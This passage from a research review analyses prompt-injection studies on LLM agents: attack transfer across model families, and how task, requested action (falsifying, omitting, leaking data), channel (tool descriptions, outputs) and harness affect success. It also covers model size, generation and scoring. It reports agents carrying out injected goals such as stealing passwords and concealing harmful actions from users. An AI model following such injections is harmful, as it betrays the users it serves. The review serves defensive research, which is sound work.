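| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

Hofer and colleagues conclude that the strings are largely specific to a model family. Results on the larger Qwen models support this, since about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded on one nearly sixty times the size of the original. However, a plain request with no optimised string worked on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in one of AgentDojo's four settings and 20% in another. Some of the attacks on the larger Qwen models may therefore have succeeded without the strings.

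The low rates on GPT-5 are weaker evidence against transfer than they appear, because GPT-5 resists nearly all injections. When Hofer and colleagues had a language model write and revise attacks specifically for GPT-5, the best ones succeeded in only 4.7% of runs. GPT-5's general resistance could therefore account for most of the failure of strings made on another model, which had a success rate below 2%.

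Strings that had to work on many tasks carried over better to other models. On Qwen3-32B they kept 76% of their original success rate, compared with 40% for the single-task strings, and they were the only ones with noticeable success on Gemini. A string that has to work on many tasks probably relies less on the details of one context, and perhaps less on the quirks of one model. In the competition, the group of attacks that worked in the most scenarios was also among the groups that worked on the most models.

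Other optimised attacks may transfer across families even though these strings did not. All of these strings came from one model, and Hofer and colleagues note that optimising on several models at once could improve transfer. They also cite AutoInject, which uses reinforcement learning to produce strings intended to transfer and has high success rates on several frontier models.

### Readable instructions and optimised noise

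Human-written attacks on Qwen3 VL and strings optimised on Qwen3-4B rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with success rates of about 1% and under 2% respectively. On less resistant models from other families, the human-written attacks worked in 25–64% of attempts. The optimised strings worked in 2–8% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no noticeable success on any other model tested outside the Qwen family. If Flash is anywhere near as vulnerable as Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the competition, the strings lost far more of their effectiveness outside the Qwen family than the human-written attacks did.

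Injections written in ordinary language probably transfer across model families, but those that have worked only on vulnerable models will probably work only on other vulnerable models. An injection that works on a resistant model will probably work on most others. Noise-like strings optimised on a single model transfer mainly to related models. Confirming this would require running both kinds of attack from the same source model repeatedly on the same targets, along with the plain request. Hofer and colleagues had both readable attacks and strings for Qwen3-4B, but they tested only the strings on other models.

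When a developer tests a new model on attacks collected elsewhere, the result depends heavily on which models the attacks came from. More than half of the competition's collection came from the five models that contributed most, all outside the Claude and GPT families, and under 2% came from Opus 4.5. A model could resist nearly all of the collection and still be vulnerable to many of the 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5.

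## Does uptake follow the task, the channel or the agent software?

The same model may follow an injected instruction while writing documentation but ignore one while fixing a bug. Uptake depends on the task, the action the injection requests, the channel it arrives through and the agent software. The requested action seems to have the most consistent effect across models, while the effects of the channel and the agent software vary more.

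### Some tasks are much riskier than others

For *INFUSE*, Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and writing documentation. The agent ran one shell command at a time in a sealed container. The attacks' goals included stealing passwords and installing malicious software. The mean ASR was 19.6% across 26,220 runs without any defence.

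The attack success rate for each task, averaged over the models, ranged from 4.6% for image processing to 51.6% for technical writing. Half of the tasks had rates below about 12%, and four had rates close to 50%. The published rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points between tasks and 9 between models, so the task seems to matter at least as much as the model. This comparison is rough because the tasks were not all tested with the same attacks or models. The first 20 tasks averaged 24%, and the other 20, which at most 16 of the models attempted, averaged 12%.

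The technical-writing task's average of 51.6% across 19 models is too high to come from one or two weak models alone. Even if some models followed every injection in that task, at least seven must have done worse on it than they did overall. But the averages don't show whether the same tasks were the riskiest for each model.

A task's subject does not reliably predict its risk. The ten bug-fixing tasks all had rates between 7% and 15%, but the six tasks labelled "Security" ranged from 8.5% to 49.1%. In the riskiest of those six, the user asked the agent to find and remove insecure cryptographic code. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably take extra care when the work concerns security.

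The researchers looked more closely at five high-risk tasks. In all five, the agent had to read project files and explore before acting, and the injection looked like a plausible part of the work. These features may well explain the high rates, but the researchers chose the tasks because of their rates and did not check how many low-risk tasks share them.

*INFUSE* does not measure how much of the variance comes from task, attack or model. Its appendix reports only associations, which suggest that longer exposure is not the main cause. Models that took more steps on clean tasks tended to have a higher ASR (correlation about 0.50), but within a single model the correlation between length and successful attacks was about zero.

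### Tool use, computer use and coding

In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attack success rates differed between broader kinds of work. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-use agents, which call functions to handle things like email or home devices. The rate was 3.13% for computer-use agents, which work through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% for coding agents.

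Dziemian and colleagues write that tool use was the weakest setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, which had an ASR of 1.1% on computer use and 0.6% on tool use. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an exception in their results, with an ASR of 16.2% on computer use and 8.9% on tool use. Three of the 13 models were not tested on computer use, so tool use was the weakest setting for at most eight of the ten models tested in all three settings.

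The differences between settings may instead reflect what participants chose to attack and the scenarios' different harmful goals. The most successful strategies also differed, and only one ranked in the top three for more than one setting. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because their scenarios came from real coding transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. The low rates for bug fixing in *INFUSE* are consistent with this, but other command-line tasks in that benchmark were among the riskiest, so "coding" is probably too broad a category.

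### What the injection asks for

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), five models turned source documents into industrial records, such as customs forms and maintenance orders. They wrote each record in one step, a simpler setting than most agent work. Of 3,000 injections, 65.1% succeeded. The average success rates for the six tasks were fairly close, from 59.0% for customs to 70.4% for both product records and quality control. Success rates varied more by requested action, as shown below (in per cent).

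| Requested action | Range across the six tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace true information with false | 74–97 | 100 | 45 |
| Leave information out | 27–78 | about 63 | 5 |
| Break the required format | 61–71 | 46 | 1 |
| Leak information | 61–71 | 40 | 2 |
| Override the original instructions | 36–58 | 30 | 0 |

The 63% for GPT-4o is calculated from its overall average. The Claude model appears as Sonnet 4.6 in one place in the study and as Sonnet 5 in another.

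Falsification was the most successful request in every task. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet complied at very different rates (55.8% and 10.7% overall), but the types of request ranked in nearly the same order for both. Both were most likely to falsify information, then to leave it out, and least likely to override their instructions. The other three models, all small and open-weight, complied with 84–90% of all injections, which leaves little room for differences between types of request.

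Watson and colleagues suggest that a falsification resembles the ordinary corrections that users often ask for. This fits the results of BrowseSafe++, where altering an agent's answer was easier than making the agent change a file or setting.

Requests to omit information succeeded much more often in some tasks than in others, from 27% in maintenance orders to 78% in quality-control reports. Watson and colleagues think missing information may be more noticeable in some documents than in others. But they did not check whether the models' clean outputs were correct, so some omissions might have happened without the requests.

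Only half of the trials were indirect injections, in which the instruction was inside the source document. These succeeded 57.0% of the time. In the other half, the researchers added the instruction to the end of the prompt, and it succeeded 73.2% of the time. Falsification requests succeeded most often with both methods, so the main pattern does not come from combining them. The scoring is a greater concern, because a program searched the outputs for telltale text. In one run, Claude Sonnet warned that a passage looked out of place but quoted a confidential reference number from it, which leaked the number even though the model had not adopted the instruction.

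Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, also found that the requested action had a large effect on attack success. They tested five models with undisguised injections. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 53% of the time overall, but injections that told an agent to raise its own access rights before taking a further action succeeded in only 2 of 132 runs across the models. The extra step may have contributed to this low rate as much as the nature of the request did.

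### The same attacks on a different kind of agent

Researchers can keep the requested action fixed and change the agent's job. In the contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 participants wrote emails meant to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. The researchers later ran the attacks on GPT-4o, which had not been in the contest, and 58% succeeded.

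The researchers then made GPT-4o a simple coding agent by giving it a new system prompt and different tools, and put the emails in a data file that the user wanted to analyse. Of the unchanged attacks, 37% succeeded, down from 58%, so they kept nearly two thirds of their effectiveness. The contest had selected the attacks for their success against other models, so this drop isn't the usual decline after picking lucky successes.

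The coding agent still had an email tool, though, so the attacker's goal remained easy to carry out. Abdelnabi and colleagues also had a model rewrite successful attacks for other goals. The rewritten attacks got GPT-4o to delete a calendar event in 45% of cases and to upload a file in 28%. The goal probably contributed to this difference, but the wording and the tools also differed.

### User messages and tools

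An outsider's text can reach an agent through a tool in two ways. It may be in the tool's output, or in the description that tells the model what the tool does and how to call it. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, compared these channels with the user's own message. They wrote 98 cases and ran them on ten open-weight models. In each case, the malicious instruction had exactly the same wording in the user message and on the tool side. Their Safety Asymmetry Score for a model is

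$$\text{SAS} = \text{ASR}_{\text{tool}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{chat}}$$

where "tool" covers both descriptions and outputs, and "chat" is the user message. A positive score means that the model follows the instruction more often when it comes from a tool.

When Syed and Yasaei made the same tools available in both conditions and used the same scoring rule, the average score was negative for both types of model. It was −11.6 percentage points for five models whose developers advertise them for agent work and −35.8 for five general-purpose models. Before these changes, the models had no tools to call in the chat condition, and the averages were +16.5 and −12.2.

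Qwen3 Next 80B, one of the agent-oriented models, shows why the control matters. It followed instructions in user messages 16.0% of the time without tools and 83.7% with them, so its score fell from +25.5 to −42.2. With tools available throughout, eight of the ten models followed tool-side instructions less often than those in user messages. Only GPT-OSS 120B clearly did the opposite, with a score of +10.5.

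Syed and Yasaei found that agent-oriented and general-purpose models followed instructions from tools almost equally often, 41% and 42% of the time. When the instructions were in the user message, agent-oriented models followed 52.5% of them and general-purpose models 77.7%. Syed and Yasaei conclude that agent-oriented models discount instructions from tools less than general-purpose models do, but this mostly reflects the difference in the user message, where following an instruction is often what an agent should do. The two groups are about equally vulnerable overall to an outsider who can only tamper with tools.

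### Tool descriptions and tool outputs

Syed and Yasaei also report that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. In nine of the ten models, injections in descriptions succeeded more often than those in outputs. But this comparison uses different sets of cases, 50 for descriptions and 24 for outputs. The output cases were weaker even when placed in the user message, according to the published counts, which are converted to percentages below.

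| Models | Cases | In the user message, with tools | In the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-oriented | Description | 60.4 | 53.3 |
| Agent-oriented | Output | 26.1 | 6.7 |
| General-purpose | Description | 90.1 | 46.0 |
| General-purpose | Output | 43.3 | 16.7 |

For agent-oriented models, there is still good reason to think the channel matters. They followed instructions in descriptions 88% as often as when the same text was in a user message, but followed those in outputs only 26% as often. For general-purpose models the figures are 51% and 38%, so much of the raw difference may come from differences between the test cases. The output cases were weak from the start, perhaps partly because the injection in the user message could appear inside a quoted email, where it still looks like someone else's text. The cleanest test would put the same instructions in both descriptions and outputs.

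The rates also depend on the tools. Syed and Yasaei ran the same models on 379 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned descriptions based on real tools. Success rates ranged from 2% to 21%, compared with 16% to 73% on their own description cases. The models' rankings on the two sets correlated at 0.62, but with only ten models the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.87.

### Where each model stops an injection

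Two models can resist the same attack at different stages. Wang and Zhang put a unique code in each injection and tracked how far the code travelled. In one scenario, an agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary to shared memory. Another agent then read the memory and sent a report.

All five models received the injection. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the code out of all 40 of their summaries, and GPT-5-mini included it in 3 of 20. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek passed it on every time, and it always reached an outgoing message. Whether an injection reaches the second agent may therefore depend on which developer's model writes the summary. The researchers did not determine why the Claude models left the code out. The models may have recognised the attack or simply omitted irrelevant text.

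DeepSeek never carried out an injection that the researchers had placed in its memory beforehand (0 of 24 runs), but always carried out one that came in a tool's output (8 of 8). Wang and Zhang treat this as a difference between channels, but the channel alone can't explain the results. In the two-agent scenario, the second agent also read the injection from memory, and the code still reached an outgoing message. The scoring may be part of the reason. An attack counts as executed if the code appears anywhere in an outgoing message, so a report that merely quoted the injection could qualify.

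### The same model in other agent software

Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness in which the model can only issue shell commands. They then replayed successful attacks in two widely used coding products, Claude Code and Codex CLI, which give the model several structured tools, while keeping the model, task and attack the same. The attacks succeeded again in 102 of 456 cases (22.4%).

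| Model | New harness | ASR in the original harness, % | Cases replayed | Succeeded again, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 9.5 | 25 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Code | 46.5 | 122 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Code | 53.0 | 98 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Codex CLI | 46.5 | 118 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5-Nano | Codex CLI | 11.6 | 43 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 15.0 | 50 | 16.0 |

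The researchers describe this as a reduction of roughly 78%, but they don't report rerunning the same cases in the original harness, so part of it may be ordinary variation between runs or errors by the judge. For example, if half of the cases would have succeeded again in Mini-SWE-Agent, the new harnesses would have cut the success rate by 55%.

The original success rates give a firmer answer for two of the models. Attacks chosen because they worked should succeed at least as often as the average attack when rerun in the original harness. GPT-4o-mini's expected rerun rate there is therefore at least 46.5%, but only 18.9% and 21.2% of its cases succeeded in the new harnesses. Gemini 3 Flash's expected rate is at least 53.0%, but only 35.7% of its cases succeeded. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain either drop. It might explain the results for the other three models, because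 their replayed cases succeeded about as often as the average original case, or more often.

GPT-4o-mini may have become less vulnerable in the new harnesses only because it often made too little progress to reach the injection. It completed the user's task in 20.5% of its replayed cases in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% of attacked runs in the main test. Gemini completed 62.2% of its tasks in Claude Code, so its lower uptake there is better evidence that the harness itself reduced uptake. But the main results list only 94 undefended runs for Gemini, fewer than the 98 successful cases replayed, so its original rate of 53.0% must include other runs.

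Attacks can also succeed at similar rates in two harnesses but in different cases. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 90 of GPT-4o-mini's cases in Claude Code and Codex CLI, and attacks succeeded in 20 and 16 of them, respectively. The statistical test they report implies that the two harnesses disagreed on 22 cases, so only 7 attacks succeeded in both. Chance would produce 3 or 4, so the lift is about 2. The model was partly consistent between harnesses, but without reruns we cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the software.

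Smaller changes to the original harness also had large effects. Nguyen and colleagues tested several of these changes on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten especially vulnerable tasks. Labelling all text from files and commands as untrusted data reduced every model's attack success rate, by 32.5 percentage points on average. Telling the model to obey only the user's request, and repeating this after every command, reduced the average rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Having the model rewrite outside text in neutral language reduced the average by 16.3 points, but the rate rose slightly for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B.

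Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in *INFUSE*, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a spending cap that cut its runs short, and they warn against treating it as evidence of robustness.

### Which patterns hold across models

The pattern most likely to be shared by different models is that agents alter information more readily than they take an unrelated action or abandon their task. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet show a similar order of compliance despite very different overall rates, and results for the agents in BrowseSafe++ suggest the same pattern. Risk also differs greatly between tasks when averaged across many models, but it is unclear whether the order of tasks by risk is the same for each model.

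Most models give a tool's instructions less weight than the user's, though GPT-OSS 120B does not. Models differ in which kind of task is riskiest and in when they filter out an injection. Marking outside text as untrusted helped all five models tested, but moving a model to another harness had uneven effects and changed which attacks succeeded.

None of these studies varied the task, the requested action, the channel and the harness together, with repeated runs of the same items. Until one does, an attack success rate measured in one harness is weak evidence about the same model in another harness, and a list of the attacks that succeeded in the first harness is even weaker evidence.

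## Do newer and more capable models take up less?

Newer models often follow fewer injected instructions than the models they replace, but there are exceptions, and general capability is a poor guide to resistance. Generation and size are separate factors. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 had a higher ASR than both its successor, GPT-5.4, and GPT-5-Nano, a smaller model of the same generation, so the newer model was safer in that case but the bigger one was not. Capability is a third factor, and scores on general tests of ability are the natural way to compare models from different developers, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

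### From one generation to the next

When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The test favoured the newer model, because participants had attacked only the older one, and 344 of the attacks were in the collection because they had worked on it. But that can't explain the whole drop. Even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 37% of the other attacks must also have worked on it, which is more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Because the test only reused old attacks, it doesn't show how well Gemini 3 Pro would resist a determined attacker.

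Nguyen and colleagues tested several more pairs in *INFUSE*. The table gives the ASR in per cent, as measured by the judge model and by the program that looks for concrete traces.

| Older and newer model | Judge, older | Judge, newer | Program, older | Program, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | 26.3 | 12.6 | 25.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.5 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
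| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17.6 | 41.9 | 15.3 | 36.2 |

GPT-5.4 had a lower attack success rate than GPT-5 by both measures, over 1,599 runs each. The rate fell by more than half according to the judge, but by only about a quarter according to the program. Neither scorer is fully accurate, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

For Claude Haiku, the improvement almost disappears under the program's scoring. However, the older Haiku apparently had an easier test, because its runs left out a group of twenty attacks that succeed more often than the rest. On GPT-4o-mini, for example, those twenty had an ASR of 46.5%, compared with 33.8% for all attacks. The real improvement may therefore be larger than the table shows.

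The published rates don't settle whether Gemini Flash-Lite really got worse between versions 2.5 and 3.1, because only version 3.1 faced those twenty attacks. In a set of 200 runs using only those attacks, version 3.1 had an ASR of 55.5%. If they made up two thirds of its 599 runs in the main test, its ASR on the other attacks would have been about 15%, slightly below version 2.5's 17.6%. If they made up half, it would have been about 28%.

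Claude Sonnet 4.6's ASR of 3.2% can't be used in such a comparison because a spending cap cut its runs short. By the program's count, its ASR was 11.4%, higher than Haiku 4.5's.

### Larger and smaller models

In *INFUSE*, the larger model had a lower ASR in some families and a higher ASR in others. ASR was lower for Gemma 3 27B than for the 12B version (13.8% against 18.7%), and lower for Llama 3.1 8B than for Llama 3.2 3B (22.0% against 29.9%). But it was higher for Qwen2.5 32B than for the 14B version (25.7% against 20.9%), and much higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-5-Nano (26.3% against 8.4%).

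Among the Claude 4.5 models in the competition, the larger models had lower ASRs, at 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Part of this gap seems to reflect concealment, because most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user to succeed. When Haiku took the harmful action, its reply also met the concealment rules 41.9% of the time, compared with 37.1% for Sonnet and 23.7% for Opus. Dividing each ASR by these figures suggests that the agents took the harmful action in roughly 3.1%, 2.7% and 2.1% of attempts.

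Opus is still the most resistant of the three, but Haiku's rate is now about 1.5 times as high, down from 2.6. Much of Opus's advantage came from what it told the user after the attack had worked. Haiku also ran with its thinking mode on while the other two ran with it off, so the models differed in more than size.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, reached the opposite conclusion about size. They put malicious instructions into tool descriptions, using 1,312 test cases built on 45 real tool servers, and ran 20 model configurations, all now old. They report "inverse scaling", meaning that more capable models were often more vulnerable. Their results for four sizes of Qwen3, with its reasoning mode off and on, were as follows (ASR in per cent):

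| Reasoning | 8B | 14B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 14.0 | 5.1 | 23.7 | 17.2 |
| On | 41.8 | 27.1 | 58.5 | 50.6 |

Vulnerability showed no consistent trend with model size. The 32B model was more vulnerable than the 8B model, as Wang and colleagues point out, but the 14B model was the least vulnerable of all, and the 235B model was less vulnerable than the 32B. The four sizes rank in the same order in both rows, so the differences are unlikely to be just noise.

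### General capability

Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between ASR and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, across all the models in the competition. More capable models were slightly more resistant to attack, but with 13 models the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.3). The 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is consistent with either a strong protective effect or a mild harmful one.

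Nguyen and colleagues report a similar correlation of −0.28 with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Their plot covers only 16 of the 19 models. The missing models include GPT-5, which was capable and vulnerable, and GPT-5.4, which was capable but less vulnerable. The plot also includes Sonnet 4.6, whose misleading 3.2% makes capability look more protective than it was.

Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. This shows that something other than capability matters, but it doesn't show that training is the cause, because the two models differ in many other ways.

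*INFUSE*, by Nguyen and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. It compared two Llama models with versions that Meta had trained further to resist injections. The extra training, called SecAlign, cut the ASR from 25.8% to 11.5% on the 8B model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on the 70B model. The size and original model were the same within each pair, so the difference must come from the extra training. But this test used fixed attacks. In the competition, where people could keep trying new ones, the collection includes 217 successful attacks on SecAlign 70B, which must come from at least 25 scenarios. Training can evidently make known attacks much less successful while leaving a model quite exposed to new ones.

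Capability can also be studied by turning on a model's reasoning mode, which lets it work through a problem before acting. In *MCPTox*, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3's average ASR across the four sizes from 15.0% to 44.5%. In the competition, however, 30% of the rerun attacks succeeded on the thinking version of Kimi K2 and 35% on the version without thinking. The collection included 211 attacks chosen because they had succeeded against the thinking version, so that version's real advantage may be larger. The two results may differ because reasoning helps against some kinds of injection and hurts against others, or because the two developers trained it differently.

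*MCPTox* gives little support to a general rule about capability either. Its most vulnerable model was o1-mini, at 72.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was at 14.9%. But Phi-4, a small model, was at 70.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models tested, was slightly below the average at 34.3%.

### When a weak model looks safe

A weak model may fail to carry out an injected instruction, just as it fails at other tasks. Suppose an instruction tells an agent to copy a password file to an outside server. A model that tries to follow it but can't write a working command does no damage, and a scorer that checks only for stolen files will record that the model resisted.

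The two scoring methods in *INFUSE* show this, because only the program requires a concrete trace. The table gives percentages for four models, including the share of ordinary tasks each completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, judge | ASR, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5 | 29.9 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5 | 33.8 | 27.1 |
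| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |

Llama 3.2 3B was more vulnerable than GPT-5 according to the judge, but much less vulnerable according to the program. The most likely explanation is that the small model often adopted the attacker's goal but failed to achieve it, whereas GPT-5 usually achieved the goals it adopted. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often mistook injected instructions for a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request, which it still completed in 94.3% of attacked runs.

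The same pattern holds across the benchmark. For the 18 models with clean runs, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.07 between ordinary task completion and the judge's ASR, but 0.46 between task completion and the program's ASR. Whether capable agents look more dangerous therefore depends partly on whether the scorer counts attempts or completed attacks. An operator worried about stolen files has good reason to prefer counting completed attacks. But a researcher asking whether models adopt the same content needs to count attempts, because counting only completed attacks makes two models with the same weakness look different whenever one of them is less competent.

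*MCPTox* has a version of this problem. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action. If the agent was misled by the description but called the poisoned tool instead, Wang and colleagues recorded a failure, and such cases made up 18.9% of the failed attacks they analysed. They also calculated ASR only over valid outputs, which keeps garbled answers from counting as resistance but effectively tests models with many invalid outputs on fewer cases. Some of the apparent inverse scaling may reflect larger models following the malicious instructions more accurately.

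### What the developers report

Much of the evidence on current models comes from their developers. Anthropic ran prompt injection tests for the system card of Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanied its release. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results below, which give the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

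| Model | Success within 15 attempts, % |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8 |

Opus became much more resistant to poisoned content from one release to the next, while GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more resistant than GPT-5.5. Going by these figures, newer models are more resistant only when their developers have worked to make them so.

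According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. The outside partners make the test more credible than a purely internal one, but Anthropic's own model came first, and the company may have had an advantage in preparing for it. After the earlier competition, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks that had beaten its own models. Any developer that trains on these attacks should improve against similar ones, but perhaps less against new ones.

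Chen and colleagues, who used looser scoring, tested models on injected web pages and found almost the reverse ranking. In their test, Claude models followed injections more often than GPT models. It is therefore not safe to assume that either ranking holds for other attacks or harnesses.

Results for different Claude releases are also hard to combine into a trend. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that model's failure rates on an older Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Opus 5's 0.2% for a single attempt comes from the newer benchmark, which replaced one that was no longer useful because Claude models had become too good at it. The fall from 4.7% to 0.2% therefore reflects both a change of model and a change of test.

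Reported attack success in coding environments was higher for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.6, but the attackers and environments may well have been different, in which case the rise is weak evidence that the newer model is worse. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, without any safeguards outside the model. For Opus 4.8, it reports that an attacker that adapts to the model succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards.

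Type of work and number of attempts made a bigger difference than most changes of model generation. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. For browser agents running Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one observation, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The result applies to Anthropic's own software, and the same model might do worse in another company's harness.

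OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol". If so, the robustness of OpenAI's models has started to improve again after stalling between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but this is the company's assessment of its own model.

### The same attacks or different ones?

A lower attack success rate (ASR) could mean that a new model resists some of the attacks that worked on its predecessor and remains vulnerable to the rest. It could also mean that the new model has lost most of the old weaknesses and gained a smaller number of new ones. In that case, testing it only on attacks that worked on its predecessor would miss the new weaknesses.

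The published averages don't show whether the newer models fall for the same attacks as the older ones. About 1,206 of the rerun attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 429 on Gemini 3 Pro, but anywhere from zero to all 429 could have succeeded on both. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, about 193 would have. Likewise, the judge found about 421 successful attacks on GPT-5 and 201 on GPT-5.4, and the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 201.

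Dziemian and colleagues ran the same attacks on both Gemini models, and Nguyen and colleagues recorded each run by model, task and attack. Either group could therefore calculate the lift between generations. But most attacks ran only once on each model, so the researchers would also need to rerun them on the older model to see how many losses to expect from chance alone.

System cards that give only average attack success rates can't show whether the remaining successes come from a few attacks that always work or from many that occasionally do, but rates for several attempts offer a hint. On the newer benchmark, Opus 5's attack success rate was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen. If each set of fifteen attempts repeated a single attack, the rate would stay at 0.2% if a few attacks always worked and the others never did, and would rise to about 3.0% if every attack had the same small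 chance each time. The reported 2.0% is much closer to the second case, which suggests that the remaining successes come mostly from attacks that work only occasionally. If the fifteen attempts were different attacks on the same scenario, the figures would instead suggest that the successes are spread over many scenarios.

There is even less evidence on individual items for false claims. In Park and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 seemed to share only some of Opus 4's weaknesses, but there were too few items to show whether it also had new ones.

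## Why would different models adopt the same content?

Different models have often taken up the same poisoned content. Their agreement could have several causes, and more than one can be true. The models may all lack the evidence to refute the content, rely too heavily on the text they receive, or fail to separate instructions from data. Similar training may have given them the same habits. The way researchers write and choose test items could also produce agreement that has little to do with the models.

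### Missing evidence

An agent may build on a false claim because the claim fits its task and the agent finds nothing against it in its files or in what its model learned in training. If every agent gets the same files, and those files don't show whether the claim is true, agents using models from different companies could adopt the same claims without having anything else in common.

Park and colleagues base their Verification Boundary on this reasoning. The reasoning also fits the shared-memory experiment of Li and colleagues, in which four models behaved almost identically when the memory held only a false claim, but differed when a true one was also available. If the explanation is right, every model should adopt a claim less often when a file refutes it, and models should otherwise differ only where their knowledge differs.

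Missing evidence explains much less about why models follow injected instructions, because an order is neither true nor false. Injected instructions often come with a claim, though. In the cases Syed and Yasaei wrote, each malicious instruction came with a made-up reason for complying, which an agent may have no way to check. Missing evidence might explain why an agent believes the reason, but not why it takes orders from a tool description at all.

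This explanation does not easily account for the effect of verification prompting, which almost eliminated adoption without giving the agents any new evidence. Practice challenge dh-47 is also hard to explain this way. The agent adopted the challenge's false claim when given the write-up directly but rejected it in the full pipeline, where, according to Park and colleagues, the challenge's own code contradicted it. That code was presumably among the files in the direct test too, so an agent can apparently have evidence against a claim and not use it, although this agent may have needed its tools to find the relevant part. The researchers class the claim as one that only runtime behaviour can settle, which is odd if the code contradicts it.

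### Reliance on supplied text

Developers generally want a model to answer from the documents and tool results it is given. Training that rewards answers matching the source teaches the model to use a supplied figure over one it recalls only partially. A false figure looks just like a true one, so the model uses it too. *Sell Me This Stock* says its agents followed false market data because of this grounding in tool results, which makes them good agents but also easy to mislead.

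If this view is right, agents should adopt false content even when the model can detect that it is false. The financial agents often did so, and even when a frontier model flagged the tampering, its recommendations were no more suitable.

Wu and colleagues also tested Claude with risk scores that didn't match the companies' usual risk. They reassigned the scores among the ten stocks in two different ways, then reversed them as before. The reversals changed Claude's recommendations by 0.32 and 0.35 on their scale of how much two lists differ, compared with 0.38 for the original scores. In all three cases, Claude seems to have based its recommendations on the figures in the prompt, regardless of what it knew about the companies.

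Some of this change is ordinary variation. When Wu and colleagues repeated clean runs, the lists from models accessed through commercial services differed by 0.17 to 0.23. The full reversal clearly exceeds that. But false headlines alone changed the lists by 0.176 and corrupted memory alone by 0.186, both within that range, so neither result is good evidence of uptake.

The researchers then tested whether the manipulation was detectable in the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B, one of the smaller models in the study. They used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into thousands of features, each active on only a few inputs. They ran 50 queries with true, reversed and randomly shuffled risk scores. Shuffling served as a control because it changes the text without following the attacker's pattern.

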